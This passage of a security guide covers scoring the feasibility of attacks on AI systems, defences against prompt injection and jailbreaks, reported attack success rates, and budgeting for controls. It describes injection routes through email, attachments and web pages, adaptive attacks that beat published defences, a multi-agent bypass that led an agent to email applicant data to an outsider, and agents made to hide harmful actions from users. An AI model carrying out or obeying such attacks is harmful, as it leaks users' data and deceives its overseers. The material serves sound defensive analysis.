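Suppose the company treats guardrails as a core mitigation for prompt injection, with two mandatory controls and no compensating ones. Its filter on incoming text is excellent and scores 3, but its filter on outgoing mail only searches for keywords and scores 1. The strength of the mitigation is the lower score, 1. If no other core mitigation is at 0, the feasibility of prompt injection is 3 − 1 = 2, regardless of the scores of the optional mitigations.

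More work on the incoming filter would not change this result. If the company upgraded the outgoing filter to a score of 2, feasibility could fall to 1. If the company instead reclassified the two filters as compensating controls, the strength would be 3, the score of the better filter, and feasibility could fall to 0 without any upgrade.

The right classification isn't obvious. Taking the lowest score makes sense when controls guard separate routes, such as email and the calendar, because an attacker can choose the weaker one. But the two filters are on the same route, so a hostile email has to get past both. The earlier attack-path calculation multiplied the steps' probabilities for this reason, and under that calculation improving either filter helps. Neither of the method's two categories allows for this.

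Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to look for errors in their rules, such as a stronger control making an attack more feasible. They ran 302 checks and found none. That is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it can't show that a technique with a feasibility of 1 is harder to carry out in practice than one with a feasibility of 2.

### Results on five open-source projects

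Huang and colleagues applied the method to five public projects: KServe, vLLM and TorchServe, which run AI models as a service; Ultralytics, an image-recognition library; and a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. They could inspect only public files, so they used 15 of the 62 controls and the 54 ATLAS techniques for which those controls were relevant.

To compare projects, they multiplied each technique's feasibility by an impact score and added up the results. They set impact to 2 for every technique, so the highest possible total was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. They then assumed that each project had improved eight controls to the top score, leaving out any that did not apply, and recalculated the totals.

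| Project | Total before | Total after assumed improvements | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | Techniques at feasibility 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

Every total fell, by between 7% and 18%, but the worst technique in each project stayed at the maximum feasibility of 3. The eight assumed improvements covered the supply chain, vulnerability handling, incident response, rollback and performance monitoring. They did not cover threat modelling, asset inventories, audit trails or any of the four controls on the projects' public interfaces. For example, vLLM scored 0 for rate limits both before and after the improvements. If a core mitigation needs a control that remains at 0, the technique stays at 3 however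 much the other controls improve.

KServe's total can be particularly misleading. It fell by 14 points, all from seven techniques that moved from level 1 to level 0, so they were already among the harder ones to carry out. The 28 techniques at levels 2 and 3 did not move. A manager could keep reducing the total by improving general hygiene without addressing the easiest attacks. The number of high-ranked techniques still at level 3 would be a better target.

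Huang and colleagues also built two controls in their own copies of KServe and vLLM. They automated the bill of materials and added a scan for security flaws to the process for checking new code. In each project, one technique moved from 1 to 0. On the same scale, this lowers KServe's total from 198 to 196 and vLLM's from 232 to 230. Two controls should achieve less than eight, but only these reductions come from engineering work, so the larger ones are best treated as forecasts.

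### How far to trust the scores

People choose how to map mitigations to controls, and that choice can determine the result. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects scored 324, and the assumed improvements made no difference to any of them. When they treated every control as an alternative, KServe's starting total was 192 and its improvement was larger than before. They suggest checking a mapping on a few representative projects. If more than, say, 90% of techniques are at feasibility 3 in most of those projects, the mapping is too strict to be useful.

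Assessors also disagree about the scores. Two people separately scored the 15 controls for both KServe and vLLM and gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases. All but one of their 12 disagreements were by a single level, and Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to have much effect on the results. That seems too optimistic, because a single 0 for a mandatory control in a core mitigation is enough to put a technique at feasibility 3. In seven of the disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not.

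A 0 can also mean that the assessor found no evidence. Companies usually keep incident plans and records of supplier checks outside their public code, so the method probably makes some projects look weaker than they are. The cassava example scored 0 on all 15 controls, which is not very surprising for a demonstration. A company assessing its own system can avoid much of this problem because it can check its internal records.

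The tests also provide little evidence about the email attack. The full list of 62 controls includes filters for a language model's inputs and outputs, but these were not among the 15 controls that Huang and colleagues tested. The definitions for those filters mostly describe how sophisticated a filter is and how carefully someone maintains it, so a filter could receive a 3 without anyone measuring how many attacks it stops.

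Huang and colleagues say that feasibility is not a probability and that they do not estimate how often attacks occur. Their method assumes the attacker already has the necessary access and can try repeatedly. They fixed impact at 2 because they could not know how anyone was using the projects, and they expect a system's owner to supply real values.

Feasibility is therefore closest to the probability of success in the company's risk formula, but it is scored on a four-step scale. The red team measured a 12% success rate for the email attack with the existing filters on, so the company should use that figure instead of a score. Feasibility scores are more useful for the many techniques that the red team has not yet tried. The company could start by testing those with a large potential loss and a feasibility of 3.

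### Why a green box can mislead

Security teams often summarise their coverage as a heatmap, a grid that shows covered techniques in green and uncovered ones in red. Companies now sell these maps for ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) reports one vendor's claim that a customer could increase its coverage from 59 to 136 of 222 techniques by adding the detection rules the vendor recommended. The vendor says it checks that rules can fire on the customer's data, which is better than only counting rules. But the total still doesn't show how many forms of each technique the rules would catch.

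A detection rule may also have stopped working since someone marked the technique as covered. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports research that found 47% of 14,652 detection rules needed fixing and one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had a coverage gap. This research also comes from a vendor, which is a reason for some caution about the exact share.

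*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's attempt to replace the green box on a conventional heatmap with two measurements. One of these, implementation coverage, is the share of known, distinct ways of carrying out a technique that a team's rules can detect. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell, the command line, a Registry edit or an XML file. If the rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, its coverage is 2/8, but a conventional heatmap could show it as green.

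The other measurement is detection quality, which combines robustness and precision. A robust signal is hard for an attacker to avoid, and a precise one rarely appears during normal work. For the company's assistant, an alert for one known hostile phrase would be precise but easy to avoid. An alert whenever the assistant reads an outside email would be very hard to avoid, but it would go off all day. A better alert would probably go off when the assistant reads an outside email, queries the customer database and then writes to an address it has never used before.

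The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tested its approach on the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state. According to CISA (2024), the American cyber-defence agency, the group has broken into the networks of critical infrastructure organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. It adapts its methods to each victim but typically follows the same pattern. The Center concluded that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in implementation coverage and in the quality of Windows detection rules. One would expect this with such an attacker, because a rule can have the right technique label and still miss the version of the technique that the group uses on a particular network.

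These measurements also have limits. The eight in 2/8 counts only known implementations, and an attacker may invent another. The Center used a language model to help compile its list from ATT&CK and a public library of attack tests. Feffer describes a calculator that scores rules automatically, but it relies on Windows logs for its data on which events a rule can observe. It would be of little use for rules meant to detect a hidden instruction in an email, which leaves traces mainly in the assistant's records.

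The percentage of ATLAS techniques a company covers is also hard to compare over time, because the total changes. A company that covered 60 of the 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 had 54% coverage. The same 60 would be 35% of the roughly 170 in August 2026, although the company's defences were no worse. The company could also raise its percentage by covering easy techniques that no attacker would use against it. It may never be able to cover some techniques, such as practising offline on a copy of the model.

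The company can itself apply the idea of implementation coverage to its highest-ranked techniques by listing the routes an attack could take and the evidence for each. The table lists these for indirect prompt injection against the assistant, using the invented figures from earlier and adding one untested route.

| Where the attacker hides the instruction | Success rate with existing controls | Evidence |
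|---|---|---|
| Email text | 12% | 12 successes in 100 test emails |
| PDF attachment | 0%, but could be as high as 14% | No successes in 20 attempts (95% confidence) |
| Calendar invitation | 36% | Estimate from the success rates of separate steps |
| Web page that the assistant opens | Unknown | None |

A heatmap would put all four routes in one box, which might well be green because the company has an outgoing-mail filter. The table shows that the filter leaves a substantial risk on two of the routes, and that the company knows too little about the other two. Before paying for another filter, the company should have the red team test the web page and run the calendar attack from start to finish. Both tests would probably take a few days, and the results could change which control the company needs.

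## What controls achieve at the model, application and infrastructure layers

Before the company buys another control, it needs to know how well that kind of control has protected others, and whether it still worked once attackers knew about it. The evidence varies by layer. Researchers can cheaply send a model thousands of hostile prompts, so many success rates are available for model-layer defences and a fair number for application-layer ones. For infrastructure, the evidence used here comes from incidents and demonstrations in which a control was missing.

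### Training and classifiers at the model layer

In safety training, a developer further trains a model on examples of desired behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions that appear inside a document. Adversarial training adds attacks to the examples so that the model learns to resist them. An attack classifier is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks anything it classifies as hostile. These controls work against jailbreaks and prompt injection, but they do not protect against a stolen password or an exposed server.

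All three depend on judgements that a model has learned from examples, so an attacker can look for an input that the examples didn't cover. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, which change their methods to defeat a particular defence. The attackers included search programs, language models trained to write attacks and more than 500 people in an online competition. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

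The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let the search program see the classifiers' confidence scores. A criminal attacking the company's assistant will often have less computing power and less access to those scores, so 90% is a poor forecast of what the company will face. But the result is a good reason to distrust a defence tested only on a fixed list of old attacks.

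The success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model with extra training against prompt injection, depends heavily on the test. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, they succeeded 9.0% of the time, and the share of tasks the model completed under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that an adaptive search against the same model on AgentDojo succeeded 96% of the time.

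Their explanation is that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. In earlier research on image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when the developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns alongside the models it attacks, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when a defending model fails, and the defending models earn one for resisting and still finishing their original tasks. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of capability and no increase in needless refusals.

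That figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 Sol against the attacker that helped train it. On an outside benchmark of indirect injection, attackers succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, only slightly below the 20.8% for its predecessor. The two tests use different kinds of attack and count attempts differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a company should give more weight to the outside test, particularly if it is worried about hostile email.

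### Success rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The table includes figures from two cards by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the benchmark results, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6.

| Model and setting | Success on one attempt | Success within more attempts |
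|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark, same benchmark | not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding tasks | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
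| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% within 200 |

The Opus 4.6 rows are the most useful for setting priorities. No attack succeeded while the model was writing code, but most persistent attackers succeeded while it was operating a graphical interface. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that clicks through web pages.

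Anthropic's results have improved since then. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That result is still compatible with a weakness in about 2% of such scenarios, and Anthropic chose the attacks. Anthropic claims that the later Mythos 5.1 has the company's best result so far on the external injection benchmark.

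Independent figures show a much wider spread between developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, the company that runs the red-teaming competitions. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Choosing a different model may be the largest model-layer improvement available to a company that can't retrain one.

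A model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers tests in which attackers rephrased and escalated their requests over a conversation. Their success rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% against Anthropic's models. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the attack success rate from 88%, so buyers also need to know which settings the developer tested.

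### What classifiers cost

Safeguards around a model can help as much as a better model. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser environments. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. Safeguards cut the success rate against the weaker Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, below the rate for Opus 4.5 alone. The older set barely reduced attacks on Opus 4.5, but a company that checked only whether safeguards were switched on would have counted it as coverage.

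Controls can make a system much less useful. *CT0* (2026) reports that in one AgentDojo test, a guard reduced successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but also reduced completed tasks from 23 of 32 to 13. The samples are small, but a loss of that size would make most products unpleasant to use.

Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by passing flagged requests to another model. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but describes the filters as "quite sensitive".

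Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many interruptions. If the company's staff receive 10,000 legitimate emails a day and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, somebody has to deal with 100 blocked emails daily. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that successful injections often looked like ordinary business notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block more legitimate emails. The paper still supports using classifiers against unsophisticated attackers because they are easy to install.

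A company that builds on a rented model can't retrain it, but can put its own classifier around it. A company that uses a finished product can usually only compare products and ask which classifiers each one runs.

### Restricting tools and separating instructions from data

Application-layer controls restrict what the software will do, regardless of the model's output. The simplest limits which tools the model can use after it reads untrusted input, as in the rule that blocks the assistant's database queries once it has opened an outside email. Until the employee starts a new session, the assistant can't query customer records, even if the model follows an instruction hidden in the email.

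The rule fails if the software mistakes hostile text for trusted text. An attacker might type instructions into the "company name" field of a web form, and the assistant would later read them from the company's own database. Poisoned memory can also carry an instruction into the next session. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, because an employee may legitimately want it to read a customer's email and look up that customer's account.

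Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tries to allow that combination safely. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its design. Suppose the employee asks for the renewal date of the customer who wrote this morning. A privileged model, which sees the employee's request but not the email, writes a short program to read the email, extract the customer's name, look up the renewal date and show it. Ordinary software runs the program, using a quarantined model with no tools to read the email and extract the name.

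A hidden instruction to send all the records elsewhere doesn't affect the program, because the privileged model never reads it. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong name. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against the company's policies before each tool call. For example, a policy could forbid emailing a customer's record to anyone outside the company.

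### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, later found similar protection but worse task performance. It ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter and recorded no successes in 629 attacks, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Progent, which restricts an agent's permissions without fixing its plan in advance, also completed 59, but at least 20 attacks against it succeeded.

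A rival's test isn't neutral, and the adapter may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) were extending CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, so they had more reason to make it work well. They tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. It probably shrinks as models get better at planning, but it was still substantial in 2026.

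Most of the failures happened because the program's steps are fixed before the data is read. If an email says "see the attached revised order", an ordinary agent can open the attachment, while CaMeL can do so only if the program allowed for it. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model must write code for results it can't see.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the protection when one agent delegates work to others, as in systems many companies now build. The team gave three agents CaMeL protection and asked the leading agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The summary included a hostile instruction from the applicant database, and the leading agent put the summary into its written request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and emailed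 the applicants' details to an outsider.

The weakness rarely mattered in their benchmark. Across 949 attacked cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% when the agents passed data and instructions through separate channels. The last figure calls for some caution because the attacks were a fixed set. One of the models, GPT-5.5, also had a 0% attack success rate without CaMeL, although attackers succeeded against it 20.8% of the time on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card.

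CaMeL costs money too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen and spent $5.40 on 17 tasks, with up to five tries at each. The models produced about 35 times as much text as an undefended agent, mainly because the plans had to cover every screen the agent might meet. Delays can matter more to users than the cost. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured three other application-layer defences on AgentDojo and found that tasks took 1.2 times as long with Progent, and 3.7 and 7.3 times as long with the other two.

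Another later design, *Kairos* (2026), lets the agent plan as it goes and checks its actions where they leave the system. When it blocks an action, it notifies the agent that the action didn't happen and that the rest of the user's request still stands. On open-ended tasks without an attack, the agent completed 51.7%, against 53.3% with no defence. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, against 55.5% with no defence. A company that is rarely attacked would therefore see little drop in task completion most of the time, which makes *Kairos* a better choice than CaMeL for open-ended work. The *Kairos* comparison left CaMeL out of these tasks because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

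### Narrow permissions and human approval

Narrow permissions, such as the restriction on the company's database account, limit what a successful attacker can get, but they don't change how often the model follows instructions in a hostile email. They fail when someone grants a broad exception for convenience, or when many employees are entitled to see everything. The main drawbacks are the developer time they require and complaints from staff who lose access they occasionally need.

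Human approval makes the agent wait for a person to accept a risky action. A careful reviewer could stop an attack that has beaten every filter, but there is good reason to doubt that reviewers will do so often. Every successful attack in the later Gray Swan competition made the agent conceal the harmful action from the user, so a reviewer who relies on the agent's account could be fooled in the same way. The software should therefore build the approval request from the action itself, showing the real recipient and the number of records.

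An approval request may not stop an attack even if it describes the action accurately. In Zenity's attack on Copilot, which used false bank details, a person approving the payment would have seen a plausible account number. OpenClaw's approval requests failed because the attacker could switch them off.

Reviewers also get very little practice at finding attacks. If an employee is asked to approve 50 actions a day and one in 5,000 is hostile, they would see a hostile request about once every 100 working days, after accepting thousands of harmless ones. AgentDojo runs without a human reviewer, so its results don't measure how many of these hostile requests a person would catch.

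The company can plant harmless test requests that staff should reject, and measure how many they approve. If they approve six out of 20, the team can provisionally use a 30% failure rate for that step of the attack path. The company should run these tests at both busy and quiet times, and require staff approval only for a few actions with serious consequences.

A developer can also check that an agent's plan includes asking for any required approval. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that may disconnect a computer only with the incident team's approval. CaMeL checks its policies as each step runs, so it might detect the missing approval only after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before anything runs, and if the approval step is missing, it returns an example of the problem so that the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects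 safe plans because it considers paths that the program would never take.

The company that builds the assistant can install all the controls in this layer. A company that buys a finished assistant depends on the settings the vendor offers, though it can often choose which mailboxes and databases to connect.

### The infrastructure layer

Infrastructure controls are mostly older than language models, and they work in much the same way for AI systems as for others.

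| Control | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication, which checks who is asking | Strangers submitting jobs, as in ShadowRay, or opening an agent's control page | The attacker has a stolen account |
| Isolation, which runs the agent apart from other systems | Damage spreading to the host computer | The agent can change the settings that isolate it, as in OpenClaw |
| Outbound network limits, which allow connections only to approved addresses | Sending data to an attacker's server, or taking commands from one | The data leaves through an approved service, such as email |
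| Short-lived credentials, which expire within minutes or hours | Later use of a stolen key | The attacker acts at once, or acts through the agent |
| Signed components, which prove who published a file and that nobody has altered it | Swapped or altered models and software | The publisher is the attacker |

Short-lived credentials do not stop an attacker from misusing an agent's own access. If a hostile email makes the company's assistant query the database, the assistant uses its own valid credentials, whether they last an hour or a year. Signing has a similar limit. A signature would not have exposed the malicious skill that researchers uploaded to the OpenClaw registry, because the researchers were its genuine publishers. It would, however, reveal that someone had altered a skill after the company inspected it.

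These controls tend to fail because somebody left them off, as in ShadowRay, or made an exception. A count of the machines, accounts and interfaces that have the control is therefore more informative than a success rate over 1,000 attempts. The controls mainly take staff time, but they also make some work less convenient. An agent limited to approved addresses can't research a question on the open web, and developers have to wait while someone approves a new address.

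Protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces, matters most to developers. A thief with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safety training and practise attacks on it offline. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 2 professional hackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. The levels are useful because a developer has to name the attacker before choosing the controls. A company that has tuned a small model on customer emails might reasonably aim for level 2 or 3. A company whose model could help to build weapons has reason to aim higher, though this is far more expensive.

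A company that rents its model doesn't hold the weights, but it still manages accounts and networks. The American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand governments addressed such companies, along with developers and vendors, in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, released at the start of May 2026. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the 28-page document, which contains more than 100 recommended practices. The guidance mainly recommends fitting the risks of agents into an organisation's existing security model. These risks include misuse of privileges, agents whose tasks gradually expand, and attackers who impersonate an agent. All of them concern who is allowed to do what, which security teams already know how to manage. Because the guidance is official advice, it isn't enough to establish how well any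 of these practices works.

### Lowering a success rate or removing an ability

Training, classifiers and human review lower the share of attacks that succeed. Restricting database access or closing a network route removes one of the system's abilities, so attacks that depend on it can't succeed however they are worded. There is a good case for installing these restrictions first.

In the earlier example of hostile emails, with half an attacker a year and ten emails per attacker, the expected loss was $360,000. A classifier that cuts the success rate per email from 12% to 3% would reduce the expected loss to about $131,000. But an attacker who sends 50 emails instead of ten would then have a 78% chance of at least one success, slightly higher than with ten emails and no classifier. Restricting the database account would lower the loss from each breach to $50,000 and the expected loss to at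 most $18,000. Sending more emails or wording them better would not raise the loss from a single breach.

The argument for removing a dangerous ability is weaker when the product depends on that ability. A browsing agent has to read pages written by strangers, and a coding agent has to run code. A defence can remove too much, as CaMeL did in the *SecureClaw* test, where no attack succeeded but most of the work failed too. Companies can often remove a smaller ability instead. The email assistant could draft replies without being able to send them, or send them only to people already in the conversation. A browsing agent could work in a fresh browser that isn't logged in to anything. After that, the remaining risk depends largely on the model and its classifiers, and a drop from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts is worthwhile.

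Removing tools does not help when the harm lies in the output. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the harm occurs when the user reads the answer. CaMeL has the same limit on a smaller scale, since a hostile email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, which an employee may believe. For these harms, training and classifiers have to come first, and the best available measure of their strength is how much effort an attacker needs to defeat them.

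The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated that cost in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models to find "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200. FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic, so a skilled attacker might still succeed. But controls that only lower an attack's success rate can evidently make it more than 50 times as expensive, enough to deter some attackers.

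Removing an ability works only if the software that removes it can't be bypassed, and CaMeL's multi-agent gap and OpenClaw's editable settings show how easily a designer can leave a way around it. For most products, a sensible order is to remove the abilities nobody uses, narrow the ones people do use, have the red team check both, and then work to lower the success rate of the attacks that remain possible. For a general chatbot with no tools, nearly all the work is in the last step.

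### Who can install which control

| | Model developer | Company building on a purchased model | Company using a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model layer | Safety training, adversarial training and classifiers | Choice of model; its own classifiers on input and output | Choice of product; a request for success rates with attempt counts |
| Application layer | All controls in its own products; clear marking of untrusted text for customers | Tool limits, separation of data from instructions, narrow permissions and approval | The vendor's settings; which mailboxes, files and databases to connect |
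| Infrastructure layer | Protection of weights, isolation of training systems and signed releases | Authentication, isolation, outbound limits, short-lived credentials and signature checks | Staff logins, removal of unused accounts and limits on its own network |
| Cannot fix alone | How customers connect the model to their data | The model's tendency to obey hostile text | Faults in the model or in the vendor's software |
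| Usual first step | Training and classifiers for harmful output; protection of weights | Narrow the permissions of the agent's accounts | Disconnect data the product doesn't need |

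## Dividing a fixed budget between the layers

The company now has a list of controls for its assistant and rough evidence of what each one achieves. It can't afford them all, so it has to choose the set that leaves the smallest expected loss within its budget. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who has to fill a bag of limited size with the most useful things. For a single threat, such as data theft through prompt injection, the calculation is

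remaining loss = yearly loss × r₁ × r₂ × …

Each r is the share of the loss that remains after one control is applied. A share of 0.2 means the control removes 80% of the loss, and a share of 1 means it does nothing against that threat. The company adds up the remaining losses for all its threats, then looks for the affordable set of controls with the lowest total.

*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) treats security spending this way and counts two kinds of cost. Direct costs are the price of a control and the staff time to run it. Indirect costs are the harm the control does to other work, such as slowing a system down or annoying staff until they find a way round it. Both are hard to look up for AI agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 of 92 papers on defences reported security, speed,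 usefulness and cost together, and it warns against comparing their figures. A company will usually have to estimate costs from its own trials.

Because the benefits of controls overlap, the team has to judge each control by its marginal reduction, which is how much it lowers the loss left by the other controls. If two controls each halve a loss of 100, whichever the team buys first removes 50 and the other removes 25. Dividing the marginal reduction by the cost lets the team compare cheap and expensive controls, but it has to recalculate the ratio after every purchase.

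### How large the budget should be

Before dividing a budget, it is worth asking whether it is the right size. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave what became the standard answer. Their model has a firm protecting one set of information. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and S(z, v) is that chance after it spends z. The firm tries to maximise

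net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before it, and that enough money can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. They examine two families of functions that fit these assumptions. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

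One of their functions gives the chance of a successful attack as S = v/(αz + 1), where v is the chance with no spending, z is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. If α = 0.00001, v = 0.5 and a successful attack loses the firm L = $400,000, the expected loss with no spending is $200,000. The firm's net benefit is greatest when it spends about $41,400, or 21% of that expected loss, which lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to about 35%.

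In the other family, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and L, the firm should spend nothing on protection if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. A rented model that readily follows instructions in hostile text may be such a case. The company would pay a lot to improve the model slightly, so it should probably spend the money on limiting what the model can reach.

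The 37% ceiling doesn't hold for every breach probability function S. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built a function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but for which the optimal spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition raised the figure to close to 100%. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), two mathematicians independently proved that the ceiling does hold if S is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

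Willemson started by observing that a firm can sometimes eliminate a threat for a finite price. A company does almost the same when it removes one of an assistant's abilities, so the 37% ceiling is least reliable for such restrictions, which usually deserve to come first.

The model's other assumptions also fit AI systems badly. It covers a single threat in a single period, has no fixed costs and leaves out catastrophic losses. It assumes a risk-neutral firm, which would treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

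Even so, the marginal rule is useful. A later guide to the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), applies the rule to an imaginary manufacturer by asking repeatedly whether another $1 million would save more than $1 million. Of two databases worth $100 million each, the one with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million and the one with an 80% chance gets $3 million. The guide assumes that the first few million reduce the risk faster for the more vulnerable database, so a fourth million gains less there.

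### A worked budget for the email assistant

The figures in this example are invented and replace the earlier estimates for the assistant. One unit is $10,000 a year. The company faces four threats with a total expected loss of 220 units, and it has 8 units to spend on five possible controls. The table gives the share of each loss that remains after a control is installed, with a dash where the control has no effect.

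| Control | Layer | Cost | Injection leading to data theft | Hostile plugin | Harmful output | Exposed administration page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss with no controls | | | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Classifier | Model | 4 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Tool restriction | Application | 4 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| Plugin approval | Application | 3 | – | 0.3 | – | – |
| Login protection | Infrastructure | 1 | – | – | – | 0.1 |
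| Network and credential limits | Infrastructure | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | – |

An obvious method is to keep buying the control that removes the most loss per unit of cost. Login protection comes first because it removes 36 for 1 unit. Network and credential limits come next, removing 40 of the data-theft loss and 30 of the plugin loss for 3 units, or about 23 per unit. The company then has 4 units left. The tool restriction would have removed 80 on its own, but only 60 of the data-theft loss remains, so it would now remove 48, or 12 per unit. That is still better than the classifier at 10 and plugin approval at 7, so the company spends its last 4 units on the tool restriction, leaving a loss of 66.

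A better set exists. The next table compares every affordable set that leaves too little money for another control. The last column shows the results if a retest finds that the tool restriction leaves 0.5 of the data-theft loss instead of 0.2.

| Set of controls | Remaining loss | Remaining loss after the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Tool restriction, plugin approval, login protection | 62 | 92 |
| Tool restriction, network limits, login protection | 66 | 84 |
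| Classifier, network limits, login protection | 74 | 74 |
| Classifier, plugin approval, login protection | 82 | 82 |
| Plugin approval, network limits, login protection | 93 | 93 |
| Classifier, tool restriction | 120 | 135 |

Buying by ratio missed the best set because it meant buying the network limits early. They looked good value when nothing else protected against data theft, but they overlap with the tool restriction and used money the company needed for plugin approval.

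The mistake loses only 4 units here, but it can lose far more. Suppose one control removes 10 for 1 unit and another removes 72 for 8. With a budget of 8, a team that buys by ratio takes the first and can't afford the second. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that this method guarantees no fixed share of the best possible result. A common remedy is to compare the result with the best single purchase and keep the better one. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, prove that this guarantees about 43% of the best possible reduction, and that the guarantee can't be higher. In their worst cases, cheap items use up the budget until the large, valuable ones no longer fit.

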